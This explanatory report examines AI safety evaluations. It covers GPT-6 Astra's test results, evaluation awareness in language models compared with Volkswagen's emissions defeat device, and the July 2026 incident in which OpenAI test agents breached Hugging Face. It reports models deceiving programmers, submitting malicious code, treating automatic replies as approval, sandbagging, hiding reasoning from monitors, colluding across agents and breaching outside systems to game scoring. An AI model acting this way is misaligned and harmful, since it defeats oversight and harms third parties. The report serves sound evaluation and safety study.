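| Serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated study | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
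| Completing a supply chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Some of these percentages are based on few cases. In replayed tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misconduct 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, though the difference is still almost four times the usual variation due to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

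AISI's result conflicts with the others. It tested the model in a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra created fake identities to deceive programmers, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews and submitted malicious code to open-source projects. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

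OpenAI's test with planted targets and AISI's test both measured whether a model would attack something outside its task, but they ranked the two models in opposite order. The results are compatible because OpenAI planted two services near the exercise, while AISI provided a whole simulated internet. But a developer that ran only the first test could easily have concluded that Astra no longer had the fault.

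### A rate measured without safeguards

AISI ran its test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These programs check what the model is doing and block dangerous activity. In its account of another AISI test, OpenAI explains that switching them off lets the institute measure the model's underlying capability.

The 29.2% rate is useful for comparing models, since AISI put all of them in the same kind of situation. It isn't an estimate of how often Astra will attack someone during customers' tasks. AISI designed the situation to resemble recent incidents, and few customers give a model an almost impossible hacking exercise. Customers also get the version with safeguards. If the safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, the rate in AISI's situation would fall to about 0.3%.

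That calculation assumes the safeguards work as well against Astra's attacks as against anything else. They may not, because the same condition could both lead to an attack and weaken the safeguards. OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal misconduct in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If a model attacked only when it could hide its intentions, the 99% figure would be meaningless.

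The product's safeguards are not a reason to dismiss a high rate measured without them. A low rate would have been more reassuring, because it wouldn't have depended on how well the safeguards work or whether someone had switched them on. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The main limitation it names is that the model may have behaved differently in the test because it detected signs that the environment wasn't real.

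Instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The gap between that 12% and the 29.2% in AISI's later announcement may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting an attack. The results suggest that careful instructions help, but ordinary users can't be expected to list everything a model mustn't do.

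### Limited access as an experiment

A web shop can learn about its customers from a canary release because the first group is a random sample of them. OpenAI instead chose the first users of Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities because it trusted them. It can learn from these users how often the safeguards interrupt honest work and how much the model helps defenders, but it can learn little about criminals. If one account in 100,000 would use Astra for a serious attack, a random group of 1,000 accounts would include such an account about 1% of the time, and a carefully chosen group even less often. Restricted access protects people mainly by keeping attackers out, and a trial without serious attacks is weak evidence of what will happen when access widens.

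The economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2023) analyse limited release more generally in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a new AI system may harm people other than its developer and users, and nobody knows beforehand how much. Releasing it to a small group first reveals the harm but costs the developer something. Developers test too little because they don't expect to pay for the harm to others, like a carmaker that doesn't expect to pay when a faulty feature hurts someone.

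An invented example shows how the developer's share of the harm affects its reason to run a trial. A new system would earn $100 million but has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm. A trial costs $30 million and always reveals the harm in time to cancel the release. The developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers.

| Expected result | Release at once | Trial first |
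|---|---|---|
| For society as a whole | −$100 million | $60 million |
| For the developer | $80 million | $60 million |

Society gains from the trial, but the developer does better without it. The developer would prefer the trial only if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. If it expected to pay for less than a twentieth, it would release the system even if a trial revealed the harm, because its share of the harm would be smaller than its earnings.

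A law that only requires testing can therefore fail. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that when testing is cheap, it is better to require tests and also make developers liable for the harm their systems do to others. Their model applies better to faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which even a small group of ordinary users would encounter, than to cyberattacks, which a trial with trusted users is unlikely to reveal.

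### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

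Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the model had also improved in some respects, including correcting the "laziness" that had drawn earlier complaints. After GPT-4o's sycophantic update, OpenAI had promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good public evidence that it sometimes does.

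The decision had a commercial cost, since Anthropic launched a competing model the same day and OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin. But GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so OpenAI lost an improvement rather than its main product. The company was also under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems several times, so it is hard to know whether it would have made the same decision at another time. The press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

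OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as more efficient and better at complex professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

### Who chooses the tests

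OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, ran them, decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough and published the results. Airline passengers would not accept this from an aircraft maker. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, complains that the launch announcement left out independent findings that made Astra look worse. Those findings were in the system card, but far fewer people read system cards than launch pages.

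OpenAI published a good deal that was against its own interest. It gave Astra a rating that delayed and restricted a flagship product, and it disclosed that the new model was harder to monitor than the old one. It has also corrected the system card publicly. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its behavioural tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September, when customers had been using the model for almost three weeks, it replaced health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

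Selective testing is harder to correct than selective reporting, because nobody can look up the result of a test the developer didn't run. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in almost all of OpenAI's own tests. The clearest contrary result came from AISI, which had designed its test around recent incidents. This is a strong reason to let outsiders choose some of the tests.

Outsiders need enough time and access to test a model well. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo found no falsified data in one set of 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three would normally put the rate below 0.015%. But Apollo considers the low rates it found weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

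### Who can require them

OpenAI's testing agreements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary, so the company could end them or offer less access. The White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary too. Florida's attorney general has instead asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without external safety checks.

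The European Union has firmer powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by red-teaming. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this by demanding information, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. The developer still decides first whether to release a model, because the Commission, unlike an aviation authority, doesn't approve models before release.

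Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, it would release about five more versions before the first audit.

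## Volkswagen's diesel cars and language models: products that recognise a test

Apollo Research put little weight on its reassuring results for GPT-6 Astra, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Ordinary software can do this too. For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected the official emissions test and kept the exhaust clean only during the test.

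### Volkswagen's engine program

American regulators test a car's exhaust indoors, with the driven wheels turning on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern makes results from different cars comparable, but also makes the test easy to recognise. In a notice to Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how software in the company's diesel cars recognised it. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, within the legal limit if these readings matched the laboratory test. Otherwise the software, a "defeat device" under American law, made the emission controls much less effective.

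The program worked as intended, and the laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, so repeating the test would only have produced more passes. Neither the routine checks of cars already on the road nor the EPA's own tests, which covered a few dozen vehicles a year, had indicated a problem.

The researchers exposed the gap without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits, according to a timeline by West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). It paid the university about $69,387 to measure emissions from American models, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

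For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and hills. They also had two of the cars tested in a state laboratory. The study didn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified those two as Volkswagens.

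| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions. The road tests began with a warm engine, so emissions should have been lower on the road. On a trip of almost 4,000 km, one Volkswagen averaged six times the emissions limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady speed, so an easier road test could have missed the problem.

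Thompson and colleagues measured a gap but didn't establish its cause, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university submitted its report.

### How a language model learns to recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can develop without anyone programming it, because the model's pre-training text includes exam papers and descriptions of AI tests, and the model learns to tell different kinds of text apart. Many tests are easy to spot because they look like exam questions or ask for a file with a typical name, such as "solution.py". Reinforcement learning may strengthen this recognition, because working out how a task is scored can help a model get a high score.

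OpenAI and Apollo Research found that o3 became more likely to mention tests of its conduct during a part of its training that rewarded ability at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. In such tests, the share of runs in which its written reasoning did so rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the tests weren't part of the training. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI also tracked "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. Metagaming increased in both kinds of test. In at least one test, it became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

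The rise from 2% to 20.6% doesn't show that o3 was becoming more dangerous. In one of the tests OpenAI examined closely, the rate of misconduct fluctuated but ended about where it had started. The percentages are also based only on what the model wrote down.

Three claims about evaluation awareness need separate evidence, though people often treat them as one: that a model writes that it is in a test, that it behaves differently as a result, and that it does so to hide something.

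### What models write and what they recognise

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model reached an AUC of 83%, where guessing would give 50%. On tasks where a model acts through other software, the figure was 95%.

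*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and repeats it with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. AUCs ranged from 76% to 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always did best. Some of the signal was unrelated to testing, since all the models rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can classify a transcript when asked may never consider the question while working.

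Counting only how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested can make evaluation awareness appear to fall when it has risen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AISI. When AISI asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

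OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the ability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report signs that models recognise tests, drawn from both what the models write and their internal activity. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, an automated investigator examined internal activity during simulated conversations. A second model then judged whether recognising a test had influenced a concrete choice. It found such an influence in 43% of transcripts, compared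 with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), the source of these figures, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the rule of three no longer gives a reliable limit on its failure rate in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of test runs, it can fail in only about 10 of 1,000, so it has about an 82% chance of passing them all. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below 0.3%. If the model also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its actual failure rate in use is 1.9%, more than six times that limit.

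*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Volkswagen's diesel cars showed the opposite pattern, polluting less in the laboratory than on the road.

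The models' interpretation of the test may explain the gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test measured respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% when they inferred that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the task. A model that mistakes a real warning for a trick has reason to ignore it. To test this explanation, Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured raised success substantially when the description was correct and lowered it substantially when it was wrong. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

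A developer that relied on this test alone might delay or restrict a model that was safer than it looked. The test could still help rank models because, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

Other experiments suggest that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour. When Anthropic reduced the internal activity linked to recognising tests in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse. Ordinary tests could therefore make it look safer than it is. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a more innocent explanation from the system card, that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and would protect real users too.

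An outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2, found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the older Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so it may have reminded the model to behave well.

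The evidence is mixed. In some studies cited by Donnelly and colleagues, awareness of being tested made models safer. In others, the direction of the effect varied between models. In one, adding or removing remarks about a test hardly changed the answers of open-weight models.

### Whether models have something to hide

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the test because people wanted them to pass when they would otherwise have failed. A language model would be doing something similar if it changed its behaviour to deceive testers. Writers on AI risk worry about this possibility, including Holden Karnofsky, who argues that tests of a deceptive AI could be misleading.

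OpenAI's work on o3 provides some of the closest evidence. In one scenario, o3 learned that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its release. The released model misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at the end of ability training. The misbehaviour included deliberately answering badly. OpenAI thinks the consequences for release at least partly motivated this behaviour. In another scenario, a model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. Its reasoning included the thought that it could lie because the board couldn't check.

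These cases show that a model can try to mislead an overseer, but the experimenters had built scenarios that gave it a reason to do so. OpenAI often couldn't tell from the written reasoning why a model had misbehaved, and it found no sign of a generally malicious character. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic treats deliberate underperformance in tests as possible in its 2026 Risk Report.

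Models also conceal things from users. OpenAI's automated audits found models that fabricated records without telling the user, according to Infobae. That is a serious fault, but a model can do this without recognising a test. Hsu and Arnesen found that models looked worse on average in the test than in use. That gap is hard to explain as concealment, although an average can't rule out rare cases.

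The purpose of a language model's behaviour is harder to establish than that of Volkswagen's software, because Volkswagen's engineers could explain what they had written and why. A model can produce an explanation of its own behaviour, but someone has to check that explanation like any other output.

### Making tests more realistic

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, developers can remove some of those details. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic computer systems, according to Business Standard.

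Test scenarios have to become more realistic with every generation of models. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at noticing invented data, obstacles that look planted and inconsistent replies from simulated software, so a scenario that seemed real to one model may look artificial to the next. AISI's results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also show that a developer can't assume a scenario is convincing just because the model no longer remarks on it. Anthropic uses other arguments for the safety of its models besides the realism of its tests.

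### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's researchers have also built tests from real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and the old model's last reply, and have the new model write a new one. Automated graders then count each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations to check their forecasts. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying its staff's coding tasks.

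Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use than ordinary tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript, it called these shares of them tests:

| Kind of transcript | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
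| Ordinary tests of ability or conduct | 98.9% to 100% |

The replay correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The replay's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming that the new model's rates would match the old one's, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

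The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live service, which they have since tried to reduce.

Replay is harder when the model acts through other software. A new model may run a command that the old one never tried, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the software's replies. When the imitating model had access to the original files, past replies and read-only network services, an automated judge chose the simulated version over the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without that access, the figure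 was 11.6%. A more capable judge might still notice differences.

Like a canary release, replay tends to miss rare failures. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. The main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API, so its rates may not apply to these groups or uses.

### Examining internal activity

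Researchers can check a model's internal calculations, instead of its words, for signs that it recognises a test. They often use a probe, a simple formula trained to detect a pattern in those calculations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with AUCs above 70%. But the probes may be picking up only differences in how the two kinds of prompt look, which would not show that the model recognises a test.

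Developers can check a probe only if they have another way to know whether the model recognised a particular test, and normally they don't. Donnelly and colleagues built a model for which they did know, then tried ten probes and two other kinds of method on it. None was reliable, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues. A low probe reading therefore doesn't prove that a model mistook a test for real use. Experiments that damp the internal activity, like Anthropic's, give better evidence of cause, but they may change more than the model's recognition of tests.

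### Comparing the laboratory with the field

Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by measuring the same cars in both settings. Hsu and Arnesen did something similar for language models, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference between tests and real use directly. Such comparisons can reveal that a test is misleading even if nobody knows why.

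The comparison comes only after some real use, so it can't protect the first users. It also needs a grader that recognises misconduct in ordinary work, where nobody has set up the task to have a clear right answer. A model can also behave differently in use simply because people give it different tasks, just as a car produces more nitrogen oxides when it climbs a hill.

Independent researchers also lack access to the records of real ChatGPT use, which belong to OpenAI. The university team in the Volkswagen case simply rented its cars, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could replace OpenAI's records. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024,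 and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. Outsiders can therefore make rough forecasts for chatbots, but Williams and colleagues haven't shown that public data works for models that act through other software.

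## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: an evaluation that caused harm

Tests of AI agents, which are language models that act through other software, can be more dangerous than other laboratory tests. Those can mislead people, as Volkswagen's emissions tests did, but they rarely harm anyone outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to tests of hacking ability, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

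### A test with unsolved tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular software weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out the classifiers that block hacking in its products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. To keep the agents in the test from doing harm, OpenAI relied mainly on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

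The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible because the weakness in the software can't be used for an attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended to include impossible tasks.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 tasks.

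### Why impossible tasks are dangerous

An agent with a solvable task usually finishes it by permitted means and stops. If the task is impossible, the agent can raise its score only by doing something the testers didn't intend. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance each hour of solving its task and a 1% chance of trying something forbidden. It will try something forbidden before it solves the task only about 3% of the time. If the task is impossible and the agent works for 100 hours, that chance rises to 63%. Real agents' chances aren't this constant, but OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message exchange.

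Training had made the problem worse. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent had no permission to reach. In other cases, agents got high scores by tampering with their environment, and those scores made tampering more likely in future. The scoring was a poor test oracle because it rewarded a correct result without checking how the agent had obtained it.

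OpenAI's experience with earlier models was also a poor guide to how well its sandboxes would contain newer ones. In July, OpenAI reported that previous models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, while a newer model that could work for long periods often kept trying.

The agents did harm without malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents had learned within hours how to produce the flags, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version didn't check how the agents got the flags, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Without that check, the test was also an unreliable measure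 of ability, since an agent could have passed with a flag it hadn't earned.

One remedy is to reward an agent for reporting that a task can't be solved. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An agent with an impossible task then loses nothing by trying a forbidden method that has a 5% chance of success. If the report earned 0.3 points, the agent would do better to stop. But an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task would also do better to give up, and the test would understate its ability. OpenAI could reward only correct reports, but it would need to know which of the 198 tasks are impossible.

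### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents causes an outage in an internal service |
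| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have compromised the service, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
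| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't realise this was happening or understand why it mattered. They dealt with the security fault, repaired the service and let the tests continue, without recognising the behaviour that had caused the fault.

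The alerts may also have seemed less alarming because the agents were supposed to be hacking. A program that probes other computers is suspicious on an ordinary office network, but during a hacking test it can look like part of the exercise unless someone checks which computers it is probing.

Google's rule of undoing a harmful change before looking for the cause would have been easy to follow here, because no customer depended on the test. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have lost some computing time and got its results later, but that run would have ended two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI would also have had to understand the problem before starting another run.

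OpenAI learned of the attack only after the victim, Hugging Face, had announced it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

### Stronger safeguards for customers than for the laboratory

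OpenAI already had better safeguards in its products. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. (The technical report names ChatGPT's software in one passage and Codex's in another.) OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on some of the agents' records. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

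A hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a test this large. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack outside systems, the reduction would still leave about 10 that would. Since the agents could share what they learned, one agent might be enough to start an attack.

OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that these monitors concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on large reinforcement learning runs. The monitors didn't cover this evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

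That claim was made with hindsight. OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the incident is no longer an independent test of them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June.

Still, OpenAI had little reason to go without monitoring. Classifiers that block hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking ability, but a monitor can watch an agent and alert staff without affecting its score. Telling the agents to stay within the task probably wouldn't have spoiled the test either, because OpenAI wanted to know whether they could solve the tasks as designed.

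### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they used other AI agents for much of the analysis, and METR admits that these agents were often unreliable.

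OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. The following matters were out of scope:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems
- OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own report

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it considered how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

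The investigation provides good independent evidence of what the agents did during the attack. It provides much less evidence of why OpenAI's staff missed the warnings, because the May observation fell outside the agreed dates and the investigation didn't cover the company's response. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI for that explanation. Forlini adds that OpenAI hasn't published its exact instructions to the agents, which would help show whether it had told them to stay within the test.

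### Incidents at other organisations

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* includes Google among the companies whose AI has reportedly misbehaved. OpenAI also described incidents involving two outside evaluators, AISI and Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. These cases differ in cause and severity, but they make it unlikely that the problem was limited to one OpenAI test.

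### Containment in physical tests

Engineers who test dangerous physical products plan for failure before they begin. When they test a gas cylinder under pressure, they often fill it with water instead of gas, because a burst then releases much less energy. During a launch, a safety officer can destroy a rocket that strays from its planned path beyond limits set in advance. OpenAI ran its test in a sandbox, but its staff had no firm rule about when to stop it.

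Unlike a bursting cylinder, an agent may search for the weakest part of whatever contains it. Engineers can also calculate the largest likely blast from a cylinder in advance and build a strong enough wall. OpenAI was running its test partly to find out how well the model could break into computer systems, and the sandbox was itself a computer system, so OpenAI needed the test result to know how strong the sandbox had to be.

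Starting with a few dozen agents, as in a canary release, would have limited the damage from a weak sandbox. But a small trial might have missed the danger, because the agents achieved together what they couldn't have achieved alone.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which use evidence to argue in detail that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI cited aviation and nuclear power as examples to follow, but described equally rigorous safety cases for AI as an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

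### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the main research model by 25 July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs and evaluations continued after OpenAI's two-week pause in some training.

These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two hours. OpenAI had announced in August that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If the allegation is correct and the alert counted as severe, the company missed its own deadline. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during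 testing. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI told Condon's news agency, AP, that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

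During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

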